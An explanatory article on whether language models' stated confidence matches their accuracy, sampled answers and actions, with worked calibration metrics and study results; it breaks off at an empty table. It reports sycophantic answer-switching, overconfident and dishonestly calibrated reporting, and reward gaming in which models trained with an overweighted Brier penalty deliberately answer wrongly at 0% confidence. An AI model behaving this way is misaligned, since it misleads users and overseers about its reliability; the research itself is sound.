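# Stated confidence in language models: whether it matches accuracy, choices and reasoning

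## What a stated confidence is and what it can be checked against

When asked how sure it is of an answer, a language model will reply with a number ("90%") or a phrase ("almost certain"). This reply is its stated confidence, which papers also call verbal or verbalised confidence. Developers would like to act on it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model can report when it is likely to be wrong, the software around it can pass hard questions to a stronger model, call in a human reviewer or withhold the answer.

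Suppose a user asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened. The model correctly answers 1869 and states 90% confidence. The user replies that it was surely 1871 but gives no source. An observer can check the 90% against three things.

The most obvious way to check a stated confidence is against whether the answer is correct. A single answer is not enough, because 90% confidence allows for one wrong answer in ten. The observer has to collect many answers to which the model gave 90% and count how many are correct. If about nine in ten are, the model is calibrated at that level.

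The observer can also compare the 90% with the model's other signs of uncertainty, a check called faithfulness. Suppose the observer asks the same question twenty times in fresh conversations. If eighteen replies give 1869, the 90% fairly describes how the model answers. If only eleven do, and the rest give 1867 or 1871, the 90% overstates the model's certainty, even though 1869 is correct.

A stated confidence can also be checked for consistency with what the model does. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses twenty, and not answering scores zero. At 90% confidence, answering is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points on average, so a model that acted on its stated confidence would not answer. The user's challenge also tests consistency, since a model that was 90% sure and has been given no new evidence has little reason to switch to 1871.

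### Passing one check and failing another

In practice, a stated confidence can pass one of these checks and fail another. If the model had answered 1871 in all twenty runs and stated 95%, its report would have been faithful even though the answer was wrong. Such unanimous errors are easy to find. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 trivia questions, then had each model answer three more times. All three extra runs repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

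Conversely, a model can be calibrated without being faithful. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) observed in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that a model could become calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. They regarded this as a kind of dishonesty that calibration does not rule out. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) separate "factual" from "faithful" calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that most earlier work considered only the factual kind.

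*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state their uncertainty accurately but then answer as though errors carried almost no penalty. By contrast, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that stated confidence can predict a model's behaviour better than it predicts whether the model is correct. A model that behaves inconsistently may still have beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) argues that even weaker models' actions vary systematically with an underlying degree of belief, though the model may not hold that belief as a probability or apply the stated decision rule to it.

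### Stated, token-probability and sampling confidence

Faithfulness needs something to compare the report with, and there are two main candidates.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picking one. Token-probability confidence is the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer. This probability applies to a particular wording rather than to the claim it expresses. Lin and colleagues point out that if a claim can be worded in many ways, each wording may have a low probability even though the model gives the claim itself a high one. Conversely, a false sentence can get a high probability because each word follows naturally from the last. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows". Researchers avoid part of the problem by giving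 the model lettered options, so that each answer is a single token, or by showing it a proposed answer and measuring the probability of the token "True".

Temperature scaling is a standard way to correct token probabilities that are too high. It raises every option's probability to the same power, chosen to best fit a set of questions with known answers, then rescales the results to sum to one. Any positive power keeps the options in the same order, so the model's top answer and its accuracy don't change. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear rescaling has this property.

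Sampling confidence is the share of repeated runs in which the model gives the same answer, as in the twenty runs on the Suez Canal. It comes closer to measuring confidence in the claim itself, rather than in one wording of it, provided that someone decides when differently worded answers agree. It requires extra runs and depends on the temperature setting, which controls how much replies vary. At a temperature near zero, almost every run gives the same answer, so sampling confidence is close to 100% whether or not that answer is correct.

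An observer can always read the stated confidence of a closed model, one whose owner offers it only through an interface. Sampling confidence is also available, but it requires extra calls. Token probabilities are often unavailable, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note of commercial models. This has made the terminology less clear. "P(True)" was originally a token probability, but Meyer and colleagues, who had no access to token probabilities, obtained their P(True) by asking for a number in a second call. By the definitions used here, that number is a stated confidence, given after the answer instead of with it.

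With sampling confidence in hand, faithfulness can have a formula. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, define the decisiveness of an assertion as the probability a reader would give it judging by the wording alone. They then take

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

over the assertions in a response, where confidence is one minus the share of twenty fresh samples that contradict the assertion. A flat "It opened in 1869" has a decisiveness of about 1. If nine of the twenty samples contradict it, confidence is 0.55 and so is faithfulness. Adding "I think, but I'm not sure" might bring decisiveness down to 0.6 and faithfulness up to 0.95.

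Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models (Nano, Pro and Ultra), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Under a plain prompt, none of them hedged, even on questions where their samples disagreed. With confidence levels weighted equally, they scored 0.52 to 0.57, where a model that is always decisive scores 0.5. When the models were instructed to express uncertainty, the best score rose to 0.70, from Gemini Ultra. Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to numerical confidence, measuring the share of sentences whose stated score falls within a set tolerance of the sampling confidence.

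*Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) describes a model that answers A with 100% confidence and then, when asked the same question again, answers B with 95%. The two numbers cannot both be right. Podolak and Verma add that it is unclear what such a number represents. The benchmark is also open to doubt, because agreement between samples is only an estimate of a model's uncertainty, and a stated confidence can differ from it without being false.

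### Expected calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

The check against truth has the most developed mathematics. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every p from 0 to 1, a proportion p of its answers with confidence p are right. No finite set of answers can establish this exactly, so researchers use summary scores. Ten invented answers are enough to show how the three common scores work.

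| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

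With ten bins of equal width, the three confidence levels fall into separate bins. The 90% bin contributes 0.6 × |0.833 − 0.9| = 0.04, the 80% bin contributes 0.2 × |1 − 0.8| = 0.04, and the 60% bin contributes 0.2 × |0 − 0.6| = 0.12. The total is 0.20, and a perfect score is 0.

That figure depends on the bins. With only two bins, split at 50%, all ten answers fall in the upper bin, where average confidence is 0.82 and accuracy is 0.70. ECE drops to 0.12 because the underconfidence at 80% now cancels some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Papers also differ in whether bins have equal width or hold equal numbers of answers, and some square the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so two published ECE values are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

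The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

The five right answers at 90% add 0.01 each, and the wrong one at 90% adds 0.81. The two right answers at 80% add 0.04 each, and the two wrong ones at 60% add 0.36 each. The sum is 1.66, nearly half of it from the wrong answer at 90%, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.166.

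The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Suppose the true chance of being right is q. The expected score for stating p is then q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. The second term is a penalty for the difficulty of the question, so a Brier score also depends on which questions the test contains.

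AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The two errors at 60% have lower confidence than all seven right answers, so those 14 pairs are in the right order. The error at 90% ties with five right answers and has higher confidence than the other two. Each tie counts as half a pair, so this error adds 2.5. The AUROC is 16.5 ÷ 21, or about 0.79, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence in the table would not change it.

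Now let the model give the same ten answers but say 70% for every one.

| Report | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% and 60%, as in the first table | 0.20 | 0.166 | 0.79 |
| 70% for everything | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

It is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is perfect. Yet the report doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, while the first report would have pointed to two of the three errors despite its poor ECE. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme case in a footnote: a system that guesses at random between two options and always says 50% has an ECE of zero. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence on its own that a stated confidence is useful, and readers should also look for the AUROC.

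The two scores also differ on real answers. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for its confidence in a second call, its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.920, but averaged 0.776 against an accuracy of 0.909. Confidence stated along with the answer did better on both measures. It also ranked right answers above wrong ones far more reliably than agreement among samples did, with AUROCs of 0.956 against 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.937 against 0.790 for Claude Sonnet 5. Stated confidence that matched the agreement among samples would therefore have been a worse guide to which answers were right. The study is small, with 99 questions per model, and its three extra runs allow only four levels of agreement, which puts sampling at some disadvantage.

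### Origins, 2022–2024

The models studied in the early work have long been superseded. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. They introduced P(True), the probability a model gives to its own proposed answer being correct, and P(IK), for "I know", which they trained models to predict from the question alone. They found the largest models well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions. Models further trained on human ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) looked badly overconfident, but a temperature of 2.5, which turns a 90/10 split into roughly 71/29, largely corrected this. In the same year Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write a confidence after its answer, using about 10,000 arithmetic answers, each labelled with the model's success rate on that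 type of problem. On new questions with several correct answers, the written confidences had a mean squared error of 0.220, against 0.374 for token probabilities. On multiplication and division, token probabilities had the lower error, 0.104 against 0.155. Tian and colleagues then showed that simply asking RLHF models for their confidence often worked well enough. GPT-4's expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for what they called the model's conditional probability. They had to estimate the latter from ten samples, so it was a sampling confidence. Xiong and colleagues had less encouraging results. Across GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and LLaMA 2, stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five, and accuracy was well below it.

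Xiong and colleagues also prompted the model to analyse the question step by step before giving its answer and confidence. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought, can improve the answer but may not show the computation that produced it. They tried misleading cues too, such as "I think the answer might be ...", on the theory that an unsure model will waver as an unsure person does. But a model may also change its answer out of sycophancy, which means moving towards a user's view because the user holds it, further than the evidence supports. In the Suez exchange, a switch to 1871 could have either cause. If all twenty runs from before the challenge gave 1869, doubt about the date is a poor explanation for the switch.

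## How well stated confidence matches accuracy, and how training changes it

The broadest recent measurement is ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026. They keep its 200 multiple-choice questions private so that models can't train on them. Fifty are spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table. Fifty are calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option, and fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known book. The last fifty ask for facts that nobody could know without seeing the thing itself, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Fifteen models answered every question three times. Each reply gave a letter and a confidence level, as a whole number from 0 to 100, and the prompt explained that 25 meant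 a random guess among the four options.

The main measure is the Brier score. The baseline is the average score of someone who guesses at random and always states 25%, which is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The table lists the top results, the five models that did worse than the baseline, and a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. The fourth column is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), the score each would have had by stating its own overall accuracy for every answer.

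| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if always stating that accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
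| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, and higher accuracy lowers a Brier score even if a model is no better at reporting confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 answered fewer questions correctly but had about the same Brier score because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. It also had a lower ECE than Gemini, and GPT-5 Standard's was slightly lower than both. The differences between the top models are about as large as the variation between runs, so their order is uncertain.

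The baseline makes some of the weaker models look worse than they are. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.22, which is worse than a random guesser that states its true chance of being right. The fourth column allows a comparison with repeating one number. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash do somewhat better than that by varying their confidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 do roughly the same, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does far worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models in the test, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

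Most models stated 25% confidence on the unknowable questions, as the prompt suggested, but unexpectedly picked the right option far more often than that. The volunteer answered only 28% of those questions correctly, so whatever helped the models was not obvious to a person.

### Newer models and harder problems

ConfidenceBench does not include GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 or Claude Fable 5.1, but narrower tests cover the first two. On the 99 trivia questions that Meyer and colleagues used, Claude Sonnet 5 had an ECE of 0.048 and DeepSeek Flash 0.029, both very good. These results are partly due to checking the answer key. The automatic marking had rejected four correct answers from DeepSeek and three from Sonnet, and marking a correct answer wrong when the model gave it 95% confidence makes the model look overconfident. Calibration figures also depend on how the prompt is worded. When Meyer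 and colleagues asked again for confidence in the same answers, using equivalent wording, it moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and crossed an 80% threshold for between 4% and 9% of answers.

Stated confidence matches accuracy much less well on problems at the limit of what a model can do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that applies differential equations to shapes. The model chose conjectures it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, gave a probability for each, and then spent up to three weeks attempting them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it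 would have got by stating 50% every time.

The forecasts still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above, and 5 of the other 70. The ranking would have helped a mathematician with limited computing time choose which problems to try first, but the percentages themselves were not reliable.

Some of the overconfidence comes from how the problems were chosen. The model picked them using its own estimates, so it was more likely to include problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. The gap would probably be smaller on problems someone else picked. The ranking result is also uncertain because it rests on nine successes, and some of those were linked because a single argument settled several problems at once.

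### Reports that barely vary

The most common fault in small models is reporting near-maximum confidence for almost every answer. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked 524 trivia questions of seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. On average, 91.7% of their confidence reports were 95% or higher. Two models never reported confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. AUROCs ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and were above chance only because of the few answers with lower stated confidence.

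Temperature scaling, or any other rescaling, can't repair such reports because it gives equal numbers equal results. If a right and a wrong answer both come with 95%, they stay tied. Cacioli also tried replacing the percentage with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", but this disrupted the answers themselves. Five models that had been right on 59% to 76% of the questions fell below 5%.

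Cacioli used one bare prompt at a temperature of zero, so the result describes these models' default behavior, and a fuller prompt might produce more informative reports. The reports did contain some information, since their average across all the models on each question had a correlation of 0.50 with the question's difficulty.

Larger models vary their stated confidence more, but often not enough. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 100 questions from each of two sets. It got 74% right on the easier set, with an average confidence of 77%. On the harder set it got 31% right, and its average confidence rose to 87%. They found that confidence also responded weakly to difficulty in Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet, on science questions from high-school to expert level. People also tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident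 on easy ones, but their confidence follows difficulty more closely than these models' did.

### Asking before the answer, and asking in a role

Xu and colleagues suspected that producing an answer interferes with judging it, so their method, answer-free confidence estimation, separates the two tasks. In one prompt, the model is given ten questions and, without answering them, estimates how many it could answer correctly. It answers them in a separate prompt.

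The fairest comparison is with a prompt that has the model answer ten questions and then estimate how many it got right, because both methods yield one number for ten questions. Averaged over nine sets of science questions, asking first lowered ECE from 24.7% to 14.5% for Llama 3 70B, from 38.7% to 13.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 17.9% to 13.2% for GPT-4o. (These averages follow from the results for each set. The paper's summary column swaps the figures for Claude and GPT-4o.)

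The gains came mostly on hard questions. On college biology, where Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet were right about nine times in ten, the new method made both underconfident, with an ECE of 17.1%. When they gave their confidence with each answer instead, their ECEs were 1.4% and 4.2%. Users also can't tell from an estimate for ten questions which answers to check.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats confidence stated before the answer as a prediction of how often the model would succeed on that question over repeated attempts. Confidence stated after the answer refers to that particular answer, which may be better or worse than the model's usual attempt.

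Xu and colleagues then used the same method to test how playing a role affects a model's estimates. They told each model to act as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person, and had it estimate its score and answer the questions. All three models gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet also gave lower estimates when acting as women than as men, and lower ones as people aged 18–24 or over 55 than as people of ages in between. GPT-4o's estimates hardly changed with gender or age.

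The model was equally accurate in every role, so its stated confidence should not have changed with the role if it was estimating its own chance of success. But the instruction is ambiguous. A model playing a layman may reasonably estimate how a layman would do, then fail to play the part when it answers. In either case, giving an assistant an expert persona should raise its stated confidence without improving its answers.

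### Failing to learn from a poor result

Trent Cash and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared people with four chatbots on trivia, American football results, the Academy Awards and a game of identifying drawings. Both groups were overconfident beforehand. People usually lower their estimate of how well they did after doing badly at a task. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* gives the example of a person who might predict 18 correct answers, get 15, and then estimate 16. The chatbots tended to become more overconfident after the task. On average, Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03 of 20 drawings, identified 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had identified 14.40.

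Cash and colleagues collected the data over two years from successive versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, all now old. The drawing game is also an extreme case, since Gemini could hardly do the task. Later models are not always overconfident. DeepSeek Flash was underconfident when Meyer and colleagues asked it to reconsider answers it had already given.

### What longer reasoning does

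Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before answering, which gives them more chances both to catch mistakes and to make them seem convincing. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. Across five sets of questions, expected calibration error (ECE) rose almost exactly in step with falling accuracy for every model except Claude, where the link was weaker. A fixed confidence would produce the same pattern. A model that always states 90% has an ECE of 0.05 on a set where it is right 85% of the time and 0.45 on a set where it is right 45% of the time.

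Mei and colleagues then varied how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini reasoned. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more. A model can solve a physics problem by reasoning, but it can't recover a date it never learned that way. On SimpleQA, the extra reasoning mostly made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

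More recently, ConfidenceBench tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, and was about the same at high effort (0.121). Accuracy stayed between 75% and 77%, so the improvement came mainly from better confidence estimates.

Mei and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning on the same questions, which is better evidence of how reasoning affects confidence than a finding by Cacioli that seems to point the other way. In the only reasoning model Cacioli tested, longer chains of thought went with lower confidence, even after allowing for difficulty. But that result compares different questions under the same settings, and a question the model has trouble with may lead to both longer reasoning and lower confidence.

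In another experiment, each model read its earlier chain of thought in a fresh conversation and gave a new confidence in its original answer. A neutral request to reconsider raised average ECE slightly, while a request to look for flaws lowered it. Looking for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### How training produces overconfidence

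A language model first learns to predict text, and developers then usually train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which reply they will prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the second model scores highly. Raters who cannot check a fact may prefer the reply that sounds sure of it, and training then rewards sounding sure whether or not the fact is right. Mei and colleagues point out that the training objective is not a proper scoring rule, so a model does not get the highest reward by reporting its confidence honestly.

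Early studies by Kadavath, Tian, Xiong and their colleagues found clear overconfidence in the token probabilities of preference-trained models, but mixed results for the models' stated confidence.

Reasoning models go through a further training stage, in which the model attempts problems with known answers and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) explains why this encourages guessing. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average, whereas "I don't know" earns 0. The reward also ignores stated confidence, so claiming certainty doesn't reduce it, even when the answer is wrong.

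Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, correctly answered 39.7% of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with an ECE of 0.53. Afterwards it answered 63.0% correctly, with an ECE of 0.37. The lower ECE may reflect higher accuracy rather than better calibration. The new accuracy and ECE add up to exactly 1, and the Brier score equals the error rate, as they would if the model stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its AUROC was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

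But rewards cannot be the whole explanation. Damani and colleagues started with a model that had no preference or reward training, and its figures already imply an average confidence of about 93%.

### Adding a Brier term to the reward

The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the confidence. Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier penalty from the usual reward. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

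reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong, so the average is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

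The second property is easy to lose. Suppose the model can choose between an answer with a 70% chance of being right, another with a 40% chance, and one that is certainly wrong. Its average reward under three schemes would be:

| What the model does | Right-or-wrong reward | Brier penalty alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the 70% answer, states 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| Gives the 70% answer, states 100% | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
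| Gives the 40% answer, states 40% | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| Gives the wrong answer, states 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reward based only on whether the answer is right is the same whether the model states 70% or 100% confidence. With the Brier penalty alone, the model's best policy is to answer wrongly on purpose and state 0% confidence. Only the combined reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and accurately states how likely that is.

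*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier penalty is safe from this kind of cheating only if its weight is no more than that of the reward for being right. With twice that weight, a model that states 30% confidence in an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up. A logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, has the same weakness because it grows without limit as the confidence stated in a wrong answer approaches 100%. In the paper's experiments, models trained with unsafe rewards did give up on some questions in this way.

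They also show that the combined reward is equivalent to a collection of quizzes, each with its own threshold t. A right answer earns one point, not answering earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. A model that states 80% confidence in effect answers every quiz with a threshold below 80% and skips the rest. If it overstates its confidence, it answers quizzes in which it should expect to lose points. Averaging the quizzes with more weight on low thresholds gives exactly the Brier version of the reward. Other weightings are just as safe, but some penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Models trained with these weightings tended to err in the direction that was penalized less.

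In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the Brier term reduced accuracy very little. On the task used for training, the model was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.0% with the ordinary reward, and its ECE was 0.03 instead of 0.37. In mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

The model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a number, which might have accounted for the gain. Damani and colleagues tested this by giving the same analysis prompt to the model trained with the ordinary reward, and its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the gain came from the reward.

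Training improved the model's overall level of confidence more than its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a model that is right 62.1% of the time and always states 62.1% confidence. On the six other sets of questions, its ECE was 0.21, which is still high but well below the 0.46 from training with the ordinary reward. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The reward used to train it doesn't depend on whether the model acts on its stated confidence, so better calibration won't necessarily make its actions more consistent with that confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using confidence that the model states during its reasoning.

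### Teaching a model its own success rate

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can show how reliably it answers, but this is slow. Distillation tries to train the model to report the same information in a single reply. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers to each question into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten, then trained the model to give its most frequent answer followed by that target.

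Cacioli calls the target self-consistency, but it is closer to a success rate, as in the arithmetic experiments of Lin and colleagues. Sampling confidence usually measures how often a model's answers agree. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, agreement is perfect, but Cacioli's target is 5%. The method therefore needs an answer key during training.

Cacioli registered the plan in advance, including a rule for when to stop. The plan was to keep only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was correct, to avoid training it on wrong answers. AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and reported confidence stayed near the maximum. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with a low confidence target. Almost every remaining example had a target of 95%, so the model could fit them by always reporting 95%.

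Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which was not in the registered plan. On 1,000 new trivia questions, AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on the model's token probabilities. As a control, Cacioli trained another copy with the same targets shuffled among the questions, and its AUROC was 0.501. The model trained on the unshuffled targets had therefore learned something about which answers were likely to be right, beyond how to write a low number.

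The model learned to report its confidence only crudely, giving almost every answer either 5% or 95%, in roughly equal numbers. Answers at 95% were right 77.1% of the time and answers at 5% were right 22.3% of the time, so both numbers were too extreme by 17 to 18 points. The reports clustered this way because the model had got 85% of the training questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, and so saw few targets in between. Accuracy on trivia again fell by more than seven points. Training on wrong answers is probably not the main reason, since the filtered version lost just as much.

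On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that was not part of the training, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4% and AUROC from 0.535 to 0.616. The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because the training also changed how the model formatted its answers. The shuffled copy would normally help explain the gain, but only 66 of its 498 replies contained an answer that Cacioli's program could read. The evidence for the rescue comes from one small model and one training run, and Cacioli presents it as exploratory.

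## How the model produces the number

Before its extra training, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554), but its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, contained better information. Cacioli fitted six linear probes, formulas that predict something from a weighted sum of activations, and the best one predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.837.

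One explanation for such a gap is that the model forms its stated confidence only when asked, based on how people talk about certainty in its training text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. The number may instead reflect fluency, so that a model states high confidence when it gave the tokens of its answer high probabilities. Or the model may assess its answer while producing it and report that assessment later.

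Neuroscientists have a similar debate about people. On a first-order account, confidence comes from the same evidence that produced the decision. Someone who lifts two boxes to judge which is heavier is more confident when the difference feels larger. On a second-order account, a separate process evaluates the decision and draws partly on other information. This allows a person to notice a mistake just after making it, as a typist may sense a wrong keystroke before looking at the screen. A purely first-order system can't do this, because the evidence that led it to the wrong answer also made it confident in that answer.

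For a language model, first-order confidence would be a readout of token probabilities. Second-order confidence would involve a further judgement of how well the answer fits the question. That judgement could still be biased. People often think better of an option once they have chosen it, and language models show a similar tendency.

### A confidence signal stored after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked for the point at which confidence first appears inside a model. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, which processes text in 62 layers. At each layer, every token has its own activations, which the model updates using information from earlier tokens in a step called attention. The model never uses later tokens, so a token's activations can't depend on anything that follows it.

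The model first answered trivia questions. In a new prompt, the researchers then showed it each question with its answer, followed by a line break and instructions to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", and the model had to give the class without reasoning first. In the Suez example, the line break would come just after "1869", before any request for a confidence level and more than a hundred tokens before the final colon. If the model formed its confidence only when asked, changing a confidence signal at the line break should have no effect on the class it chooses.

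Kumaran and colleagues changed the activations there in four ways. In one, activation steering, they subtracted the average activations for 25 answers that the model rated "No chance" from the average for 25 that it rated "Almost certain". They used only correct answers, so the difference reflected confidence and not correctness. They then added this difference to the activations for other questions, or subtracted it.

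For patching, they replaced the tokens of the answer with averages from other questions, which lowered confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at a single position and layer to see how much confidence returned. For noising, they replaced one position with an average and left the rest unchanged.

In the last experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from another question. The model's confidence moved towards that of the question that supplied the activations, which suggests that the line break stores more than the content of the answer. To control for general disruption, they also swapped activations between questions with similar confidence.

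| Experiment | Line break after the answer | Next token (control) | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
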